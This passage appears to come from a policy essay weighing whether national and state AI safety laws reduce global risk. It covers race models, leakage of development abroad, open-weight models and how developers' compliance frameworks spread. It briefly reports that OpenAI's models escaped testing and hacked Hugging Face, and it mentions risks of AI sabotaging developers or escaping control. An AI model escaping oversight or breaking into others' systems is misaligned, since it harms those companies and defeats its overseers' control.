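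Yet a small share of a very large benefit can still outweigh the drawbacks of a law. If a catastrophe would kill one person in ten worldwide, a law that lowered its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save 45,000 European lives in expectation, which could justify considerable trouble over trade. Leicht acknowledges that some advocates regard reducing existential risk as a small country's first national priority, but he answers that nobody has had much success persuading governments of this. That may be true, but it concerns what governments will currently accept, and they could be wrong about their own interests.

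### What Leicht would have middle powers do

Leicht wants advocates to help middle powers cope with AI that other countries build. He starts with resilience to misuse. Criminals will see rich populations as targets for extortion and terrorism, and governments that give little attention to AI may be slow to defend them. He proposes funding technologies that protect against dangerous AI capabilities, and thinks Europe's rearmament gives governments a reason to pay for them.

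The AI Act leaves many risks for such a programme to address. The Elcano Royal Institute examined how the Act covers nine kinds of malicious use and found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. Four had no direct coverage, including biological and chemical weapons, for which only the general duties on the most capable models apply. Elcano concludes that the EU should strengthen the Act. Leicht expects that the EU will have to fund defences instead because he thinks it can't regulate the models, but that is the point in dispute. If the EU can regulate them even a little, it may want to both strengthen the Act and fund defences.

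Leicht's second concern is economic. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the US government can tax the AI companies and redistribute the money. In a middle power, the wages disappear and much of the revenue goes abroad. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he recommended more flexible labour markets, corporate income tax to fund the transition, and a strong position in industries that AI developers will need, such as advanced manufacturing.

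He also wants advocates to help write national AI strategies, even if this makes governments less interested in safety regulation for now. He argues that badly prepared countries could go to war over sudden shifts in power, or use their hold on the semiconductor supply chain to try to halt AI development. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

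That strategy depends on having access to the models. After the US government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, Leicht wrote in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Washington had cut off its allies as a side effect of a domestic decision. He estimated that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer. Having one would give the coalition's members the direct power over a developer that California has now, but he told Reed that the project probably won't happen.

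Leicht gives two reasons why advocates can't just add this work to what they already do. The movement has limited money and few capable people, and supporting unpopular regulation loses advocates the credibility they need on other subjects. Funders could measure and partly remedy the shortage of people. The loss of credibility is Leicht's own interpretation of politics, though he reports that some organisations already working on national strategy do so quietly and avoid association with the rest of the movement. Both constraints apply mainly to advocates, since a government with thousands of officials can enforce an AI law while it pays for better defences against cyberattacks.

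In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthonio Oladimeji denies that serving the national interest and reducing global risk are separate strategies. He argues that a Nigerian official who understands AI misuse and failures of oversight can both protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. Training officials is a good example of work that serves both aims, but it puts no duty on foreign developers, so it doesn't show that regulating them is worthwhile.

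A plan from the research organisation Forethought comes closer to showing that the aims are compatible. It advises middle powers to build economic and military leverage, mainly to secure access to frontier AI, and then to demand a slowdown if one country seems about to dominate the rest. Leicht allows for something similar when he says that middle powers might influence AI development again once they are strong. He and Forethought therefore disagree largely about when to use the leverage. Waiting makes sense if middle powers will be stronger later, but Forethought expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls further ahead.

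## The case that a country regulating alone helps less careful rivals

Most of Leicht's criticism doesn't apply to laws passed where the developers are based, but some people object to those laws too. They worry that if the United States or California slows its own developers, less careful developers elsewhere will do more of the world's AI development, and everyone will be in more danger.

A country that regulates AI alone could help less careful rivals in three ways. Developers could move to a place without the law, foreign rivals could catch up while the regulated companies spend time complying, or users could switch to models that the law doesn't reach, especially open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A law can cause one of these without the others. For example, a strict limit on what chatbots may answer could drive many users to foreign models without causing any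 company to move.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder across borders. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Companies can reason the same way, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

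### How a race can make developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

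A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

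s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The teams also become more reckless if they know how capable everyone is. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to about 67%. Laws requiring developers to publish reports on their models could have the same effect, but probably a small one, because developers can already learn a lot about each other's capabilities by using each other's products.

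When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. The leading team takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team enough reason to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include a government, but a law that binds only the leader is easy to add. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a law requires 0.8, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5, and it will do so because winning gives it a payoff of about 0.5, while losing gives it only 0.4. The law therefore raises the probability of disaster from 40% to about 50%.

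The result changes if the leader's closest rival is in the same country. Suppose a second domestic team is only 0.05 behind the leader, while the best foreign team is 0.3 behind. Competition at home then pushes the leader's safety down to 0.1. A law that binds both domestic teams can raise it to 0.6 before the foreign team would want to overtake. The law lets the country use its lead over foreign teams for safety, when its own companies would otherwise have wasted that lead racing each other. The leading American developers compete closely with one another, so this version seems more realistic than the single-leader version. It still implies that a law can be too strict for the size of the lead.

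The model has one round and one winner, so nobody can slow down for a while and then speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. In one pattern of play in the paper, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. So a leader can have a selfish reason to pause even if its rival never does, and a law that required the same pause would do it little harm.

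*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a catastrophe would hurt a player just as much whether or not it waits, the player races for the prize however high the risk is, because waiting doesn't protect it. This result depends heavily on assuming that a player's own restraint doesn't make catastrophe less likely. That might be true of a developer far behind the leaders, but it is much less plausible for one of the two or three companies with the most dangerous models.

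### How much leakage it takes to cancel the benefit

A simple calculation shows how much activity would have to leave before a law did more harm than good. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a law cuts the risk from the activity it covers by a fraction r. Because of the law, a share m of the activity moves to places where the risk per unit is k times what it was at home before the law. If total risk was 1 before, it is now (1 − m)(1 − r) + mk, and it has fallen if

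r(1 − m) > m(k − 1)

The left side is the risk the law removes from the activity that stays, and the right side is the extra risk from the activity that moves. They are equal when m = r/(r + k − 1).

| Cut in risk at home (r) | Relative risk elsewhere (k) | Break-even share (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 33% |

If a law cuts risk by 20% and rivals are 50% more dangerous, more than a quarter of all activity would have to leave before the law did harm. If the law cuts risk by only 5%, the threshold falls to 9%. Weak laws aren't necessarily more dangerous, though, because they also give companies little reason to leave.

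The calculation's biggest omission is the value of time and of a lead. A law that delays the leading developers by two months brings their rivals two months closer, but the calculation counts it as a pure gain, because no activity has moved and m is zero. A careful developer might have used those months to test a dangerous model before anyone else had one like it. A lead may also help in diplomacy. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

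*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post from 2023, adds that a law that uses up three months of a country's lead now leaves three months less for a later period, when models may be more dangerous and regulators may know better what to require. The US may regain part of its lead, though, because Chinese developers learn from published American research and so may slow down somewhat when American companies do.

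The calculation also treats risk as proportional to activity. If one very careless developer could cause a catastrophe alone, it matters much more which company moves than how many do.

### Whether developers move

No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or its training because of an AI safety law, though companies and their allies have raised the possibility. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if the EU's regulations were too burdensome. OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Alliance, an industry group, warned that New York's RAISE Act might force companies to move research out of the state or stop working with its universities.

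In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores replies that New York put similar duties on banks to protect their computer systems, and "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware." He sponsored the act, so he has an interest in the comparison. A bank may also have more reasons to be in New York than an AI laboratory does, which would weaken the comparison.

OpenAI's behaviour in California is more direct evidence. It had opposed SB 53, but after its own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had obvious reasons to look cooperative after the hack, but it would be odd for a company planning to leave over SB 53 to ask for a stronger version of it.

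All this evidence comes from laws that demand little of companies. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Companies' willingness to stay in a jurisdiction with a reporting law is weak evidence of what they would do if a regulator could block a model for six months.

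#### What compliance costs

Estimates suggest that the direct costs of compliance are tiny. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest rules then being negotiated in the EU for general-purpose models. It assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, outside evaluations, documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, these would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of nearly €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth as many operations, the share is 1.34%.

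€1.4 million is about 0.3% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year, and less than 0.01% for one that brings in $20 billion. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, and it counted only work it thought companies weren't already doing.

Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, also arrived at a small compliance burden. *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used several language models to estimate the work that the RAISE Act would require of a frontier developer, based on a version of the bill that was stricter than the final one. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Having chatbots guess is a poor method, but the usual methods may not be much better. AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's article, calls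 estimates of what AI laws cost "notoriously unreliable".

Some published figures are much higher. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. A 17% overhead could matter a great deal to a small company making a hiring tool, but €400,000 would be a tiny share of a frontier model's budget.

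None of these estimates includes the cost of delay. If testing holds back a model that would have earned $100 million a month, each month of delay costs the developer about 70 times as much as the compliance work in The Future Society's estimate. Companies with a real grievance would therefore probably complain about delays, and legislators who want to keep them have more reason to worry about waiting periods than about paperwork.

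#### What a developer would have to move

A frontier developer trains such a model only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), but it needs enormous data centres to do so. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific will host over 90% of the leading firms' projected AI computing capacity. Those regions contain most of the world's economy, so the finding rules out very few places a developer could move to. The paper also describes the Middle East as an emerging location, with fiscal incentives and little competition for land.

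A developer might not need to go that far. A commenter on *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* suggested that Canada and Mexico would be good places for large data centres, though he thought Canada might well copy American rules if the US pressed it to. A developer might be able to train a model abroad and keep its staff at home, but the home government could still punish the company, so the move would achieve little.

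The home government may also have some power over the foreign data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that the company running a data centre is often based in another country. A government can use its authority over that company as a "hook" into sites abroad, although a legal claim doesn't guarantee control in practice. Chips are another source of leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that access to the latest generation could depend on whether a developer accepts oversight, a condition only a national government could impose.

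Moving the staff could be harder. Engineers who don't want to emigrate can often find work at a rival nearby, and a developer that lost many of them would fall behind for reasons unrelated to the law. Moving from California to Texas is much easier than moving abroad, so engineers' reluctance to move protects a national law more than a state one.

#### Laws that follow the customer

A company also gains little by relocating if the law applies to anyone who sells in the market, as the EU's and New York's laws do. Yew and colleagues point out that the EU's Act even covers AI systems abroad if people use their outputs in the EU, and that it requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

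In the earlier model of the company's choice, a developer that moves abroad but keeps its customers still pays for compliance. It avoids that cost only by giving up the revenue from those customers. A developer with customers in Europe, California and New York would lose far more revenue than the few million dollars it would save on paperwork.

This reply works best for finished products that companies sell openly. It doesn't help much if a developer trains a dangerous model abroad and uses it only internally, because then there may be no sale for the law to apply to.

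A company may also escape a law without relocating. Yew and colleagues describe how, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that didn't meet the legal definition. For AI, Brookings reports a worry that companies will keep their models slightly below 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU's AI Act by mid-2025, but most of its rules didn't apply yet.

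### Whether foreign rivals catch up

A law can make a country lose its lead even if no company moves abroad. How much this matters depends on how big the lead is, how long the law delays the country's leading companies, and whether the rivals are in fact less careful.

The American lead over China seems to be less than a year. Axios reports a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. A law that delayed American developers once by a month would shorten such a lead by an eighth. If it added another month of delay with each new model, the lead would be gone after eight models. A law that only requires companies to publish what they already do wouldn't shorten the lead at all.

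*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* argues that a law requiring only what developers already do doesn't slow them down, but doesn't improve safety much either. It tentatively advises the American government to avoid slowing the leading developers much and to concentrate on measures that don't affect their speed, such as incident reporting and liability.

Some safety rules, such as those on protecting model weights from theft, also slow foreign rivals. A Chinese company that can't steal or copy an American model has to use its own time and chips to build one, so good security could lengthen the American lead.

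Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety rules in the hope of staying ahead in the AI race. He argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for the extra speed to be worth much, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He adds that regulation often does little harm to innovation, citing research that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

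His point about short leads works well against people who expect deregulation to bring lasting dominance, but it doesn't show that a short lead is worthless. If a dangerous capability arrives during those few months, it may matter a lot who has it first and whether they can safely take the time to stop and test it. The environmental evidence is also of limited use here, because a car company can fall a few months behind a rival without the rival gaining anything decisive. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is also true of AI.

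#### What China requires of its developers

The race argument usually assumes that Chinese developers are less careful (k is well over 1 in the notation above). Chinese developers are regulated, but much of the regulation concerns other risks. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Chinese policy as focused on aligning AI with "core socialist values", along with transparency and workers' rights. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for publicly available services that could influence public opinion. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

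A Chinese standards committee has paid more attention to catastrophic risks. The second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, discusses the risks that AI could escape human control or help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and companies can't be fined for ignoring it. Unlike California's law, none of these documents requires developers to publish how they will deal with catastrophic risk and then follow what they published.

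National rules as written may also be a poor guide to how they work in practice. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that authority over AI is more centralised in China than in the United States, but that Chinese local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with policies. China's central government already checks chatbots for political content, so it could probably impose safety tests quickly if it wanted to. In that respect, China may be better placed than the United States to regulate its developers.

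The 2023 forum post gave its author's impression that leading American laboratories were much safer than leading Chinese ones. This is harder to take for granted after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. American developers have more powerful models, so their mistakes can be worse even if the developers are more careful. If k is close to 1, leakage to China does little harm, and the case against regulating alone depends mostly on which country should be more powerful.

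### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest for any national law to control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them to their own computers, remove the safeguards by further training, and keep using the result even if governments prohibit it. A law in the developer's home country can stop the developer from publishing more models, but it can't retrieve the copies people have already made.

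Until recently, American law had considerable power over open models, because Meta released most of the important ones. According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), all the open models that attracted much discussion in the year to February 2026 came from China. A Californian law has little power over a model that a company in Beijing posts online.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap on its capabilities index is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag was three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

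Test scores may overstate how close the open models are to closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. But the open models are now good enough for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything economically valuable in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

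A law will make users switch to open models only if it makes the closed models worse for them. Hardly anyone will abandon a chatbot because its developer has published a safety framework, but some people might if the chatbot started refusing ordinary questions about chemistry or computer security. Many others use open models because those models are cheap or private. These users would do so without any law, so they shouldn't count towards m.

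Criminals have the most reason to switch models, because they are the users the safeguards are meant to stop. Suppose a closed model becomes good at finding security flaws in January, and its developer blocks its use for attacks to comply with a law. If the current lag in cyber capabilities holds, an open-weight model will be about as good by July or August, with safeguards that a competent criminal can remove. The law would then have delayed this kind of misuse by about half a year. Software companies can use the closed model to find and fix the flaws during that time, but if nobody fixes them, the benefit ends once the open-weight model catches up.

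A safety law works better against accidents inside the leading companies, such as a model escaping its developer's control. These accidents can happen before any open-weight model has the same abilities, and the availability of models in China doesn't prevent them.

Governments could also regulate the companies that run open-weight models for other people, but New York's law doesn't. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer. So an American firm could sell access to GLM-5.3 without having to publish a framework or report an incident under the act. Extending the law to large hosts would cover most business use, since most businesses would rather rent a model than buy the hardware to run one, but it wouldn't cover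 a criminal group running a model on its own computers.

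## Whether developers apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere

When the EU makes a developer test a model for dangerous abilities, people in Brazil benefit only if the developer acts on the results there too. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung could only predict whether companies would do this. Frontier developers have been subject to the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 and to California's law since January 2026. They have published enough about their compliance to test part of the prediction.

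A developer's compliance with its home state's law can look like market spillover. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, and California's law doesn't limit a developer's safety framework to the models it offers Californians. If Anthropic follows its framework for customers in Brazil, it may just be obeying California law. Better evidence of spillover comes from duties that only the EU imposes, and from companies based outside the jurisdiction that made the rule.

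### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every company that provides general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which deals with severe risks, is for the few companies whose models fall in the AI Act's strictest tier.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The list has shrunk slightly since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories, but it still includes all the large developers that Euronews named.

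Anthropic said it made its decision because the Code promotes transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long favoured. xAI said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Outlook Business (2025) reports that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta refused to sign because of what it called legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land (2025).

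Companies also had a more practical reason to sign the EU code of practice, because they expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The article also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, so Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from the law.

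The signatures show that most leading Western developers would rather comply than leave the European market, which is the first half of Bradford's argument. They aren't evidence for the second half, that developers will also apply European rules elsewhere, because signatories make no promise about how they will treat customers in other countries.

### What the compliance documents cover

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. All twelve developers had published one by the end of February 2025, months before the EU finished the Code and California passed SB 53. The existence of a framework is therefore poor evidence that a law has spread. What developers added once the laws applied is more useful evidence.

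#### Anthropic's framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework while keeping its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023. Its announcement says the new framework will be used to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that it describes how the company handles severe risks from "our frontier models". The announcement states no geographical limit. Anthropic also acknowledges in it that much of the framework grew out of existing practice.

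Zhu found that the clause on revisions in Anthropic's framework follows California's law almost word for word. Anthropic promises to justify a revision within the 30 days the law allows, and to list the changes. California doesn't require the list, but the EU's Code does, so Anthropic may have written one clause to satisfy both.

The risks Anthropic listed in its framework in December were cyberattacks, AI systems that sabotage their developers or escape control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In March 2026 it added preliminary risk levels for "harmful manipulation", meaning the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The EU's Code covers this risk, but California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't. Anthropic put the new risk levels in the document it had published to comply with Californian law, although it could have written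 a separate one for Europe.

#### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 28, 2026, names California's law and the EU's Code as the two sets of rules it is meant to satisfy. Mondaq (2026) describes the framework as designed to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI doesn't name New York or Illinois in it, but their laws are very similar to California's, so a framework that satisfies California's law will satisfy much of what theirs require.

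OpenAI's framework covers every model that counts as a frontier model in California or as a systemic risk in the EU. Both definitions depend mainly on the computation used in training, and OpenAI adds no condition about where users live. A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations falls under the framework only because of the EU's definition. If OpenAI applies its process to such a model before releasing it anywhere, people outside Europe benefit from a European rule.

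OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. It names no country here either, so it would break its own rule if it judged a model too dangerous for Europe and released it unchanged in Brazil. But it says it adjusts safeguards to how it releases and distributes a model. That would allow a filter that runs in only one market, the kind of splitting the sceptics expect.

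OpenAI's framework includes harmful manipulation too, so this European category now appears in the documents of two Californian companies. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not defined capability levels for it, as it has for the others. It thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The EU has got OpenAI to list the risk, but apparently not yet to settle on a way of testing for it.

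Some duties apply more narrowly. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. These include any model it sells in Europe, even when Americans are using it, so the promise excludes only models withheld from Europe. Reassessing a model could lead to better safeguards for users everywhere, although OpenAI doesn't promise this.

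OpenAI also promises to write a remediation plan if it finds that it has failed to follow the EU's Code, but makes no such promise for California's law. Its framework makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with California's law in the United States and OpenAI Ireland responsible for complying with the Code in the EU. It names no one responsible to users in the rest of the world. A Brazilian regulator could read the framework and find that OpenAI had broken a promise in it, but would need a Brazilian law to act on that finding.

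### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies have repeatedly kept AI products out of Europe or released them there late. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to make its products work with competitors' products. European iPhone users got the features in the spring of 2025.

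In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its dispute with regulators was about whether privacy law allowed it to train AI on people's posts. When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could process images.

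Privacy regulators have also acted directly. In March 2023 Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT for alleged breaches of the GDPR, and in August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data from the social network X to train xAI's Grok model. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) traced what OpenAI and xAI did next.

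About a month after the ban, OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for using personal data and of how it trains its models. It later published instructions for opting out of the use of one's data in training, and both its general and European privacy policies came to offer this choice. OpenAI thus extended to all users at least part of what a European regulator wanted. xAI took nearly three months to respond and added a section for Europe, which it later moved into a separate European addendum. Tao and colleagues stress that the timing doesn't prove that the regulators caused either company's changes.

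These cases are good evidence that d, the cost of keeping a separate version, can be low. Apple only had to leave some features switched off for Europeans, and Meta only had to add a sentence to a licence. The cases are much weaker evidence about safety law, because the companies blamed privacy or competition rules each time, and all of this happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A company may also give its reason partly to pressure regulators, hoping that Europeans who miss a feature will blame Brussels.

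A frontier safety rule could still delay a model's release in Europe if it required a regulator's approval first. The developer could release the model elsewhere in the meantime, and people outside Europe would then be the first exposed to any danger the rule was meant to catch. The EU's current rules require assessments and reports but not approval before release, so developers have had little reason to release elsewhere first.

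### What privacy law shows

Privacy law offers a longer record of how companies treat people whom a European rule doesn't protect. In the most relevant study, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from twelve months before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 to six months after. They measured how often each site connected its visitors to outside companies, such as those that sell advertising or count visitors.

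The websites cut these connections substantially, and so did websites that the GDPR didn't legally bind. The reductions were largest among less popular sites and for connections that collected personal data. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal broke two months before the law took effect, so the GDPR may not explain the whole fall. Even so, this is much better evidence of spillover than the student thesis that Siegmann and Anderljung relied on, because it measures what websites did and not just what rights they offered.

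The same pattern may not hold for frontier AI. Removing an advertiser's code from a website is cheap, and removing it for everyone may be easier than working out where each visitor lives. Testing a frontier model more thoroughly can delay its release, which costs far more. Many small websites may also have complied because they weren't sure whether the GDPR covered them, but OpenAI has lawyers who know which duties apply where, as its framework shows.

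In one respect, though, rules on frontier AI should spill over to other countries more readily than the GDPR. The GDPR gives rights to individuals, so a company can grant them to people in France and refuse them to people in the United States, whereas a change made to a model during training affects everyone who uses that model.

#### Privacy policies and the AI Act

Tao and colleagues looked for signs of both the GDPR and the AI Act in what AI companies tell their users. They narrowed 19 language model developers to 11, from five countries, whose models had spread internationally and whose documents were in English. They gathered 74 versions of these companies' privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, up to August 2025. A program compared successive versions and found 3,463 changed sentences, which two of the researchers sorted by subject. They then matched the changes to 18 events,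 such as product launches and investigations.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the GDPR's influence has lasted into the age of language models, whereas the AI Act has left "only faint traces". Five companies, including China's DeepSeek, identified a "data controller", a legal role that the GDPR defines. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the GDPR's articles on sending data abroad. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the AI Act, in a set of additional terms about responsibilities under AI laws.

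This is a weak test of whether the Act has changed safety practice. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in the last month of the data. Privacy policies are also the wrong place to look, because they tell users what happens to their personal data. No developer would be expected to use one to explain how it tests whether its models can help with biological weapons. OpenAI discusses the Code at length in its compliance framework, but the study didn't cover documents of that kind. For Google and Meta, the researchers used only supplementary documents about AI and left out the main privacy policies, which cover each company's whole business.

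Counting references to a law can understate or overstate its influence. Tao and colleagues found that companies were starting to replace the names of particular laws with general phrases, as when OpenAI changed a mention of California's privacy act to "local law". A law can disappear from the text and still shape what the company does. A European term can also spread without any pressure from the European market, because a lawyer who copies a competitor's text will copy its legal terms too. xAI and Alibaba appear to have copied a passage about user feedback from Anthropic's policy with light edits.

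The study is more useful as evidence that developers vary their terms by jurisdiction. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic has a section for Brazilians, and Meta has separate terms for Britain. These companies run much the same models everywhere but give users different legal rights depending on where they live.

### Which duties have travelled

On paper, developers most readily apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere when those rules require them to identify risks, assess a model before release and publish how they do this. These duties apply to the model itself, so a developer would gain little by writing a second set for other countries. The best example is harmful manipulation, a risk that two Californian companies added to their general frameworks although only Europe asked for it. It is harder to establish whether they act on it outside Europe.

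Developers have mostly not extended duties owed to a particular government or group of users beyond the jurisdiction that imposed them. OpenAI reports incidents to whichever authorities the law specifies, corrects breaches of the Code under a plan specific to the Code, and gives Europeans a separate privacy policy. The pattern is clearest for features that a company can switch off by country, which have stayed in one market.

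Companies may also adopt the strictest of several similar rules for simplicity. Illinois requires a developer to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a law firm writing on Mondaq advises clients to design their incident response around that deadline. A developer that does so will also find out faster what went wrong when an incident happens in California. No developer is yet known to have followed this advice.

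Using one rule everywhere can also lower a standard. Microsoft, based in Washington State, which had neither law, had promised to review its safety framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed the interval to twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval the EU's Code allows, according to Zhu. The legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter commitment in Microsoft's worldwide policy.

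xAI's framework changed in a similar way. It had promised to keep its models' rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK below one half. In June 2026 it replaced that number with general "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase that closely resembles the Code's. xAI gave no explanation, so the Code may not be the cause.

None of this shows how developers would respond to the kind of rule that would matter most, one requiring an expensive safeguard that their home state doesn't require. Developers have so far extended rules that cost them little or that they had mostly followed already. If the EU required a developer to weaken a profitable model's hacking abilities, the developer would have to weaken them for everyone, filter the model for Europeans or keep it out of Europe. The experience of Apple and Meta suggests that developers would seriously consider the last two.

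## Whether other governments copy the law

A developer that voluntarily follows a foreign rule everywhere can stop when the rule becomes inconvenient, except in countries that have passed the same rule. Legislative spillover could therefore protect people abroad more reliably than market spillover, and it would work even for duties that a company can easily limit to one market.

Many countries copied the GDPR, and supporters of the AI Act hoped they would copy it too. So far, almost no country has copied the EU's rules for frontier models. In the United States, however, three states have passed nearly identical laws in less than a year, and members of Congress are using them as a template.

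### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

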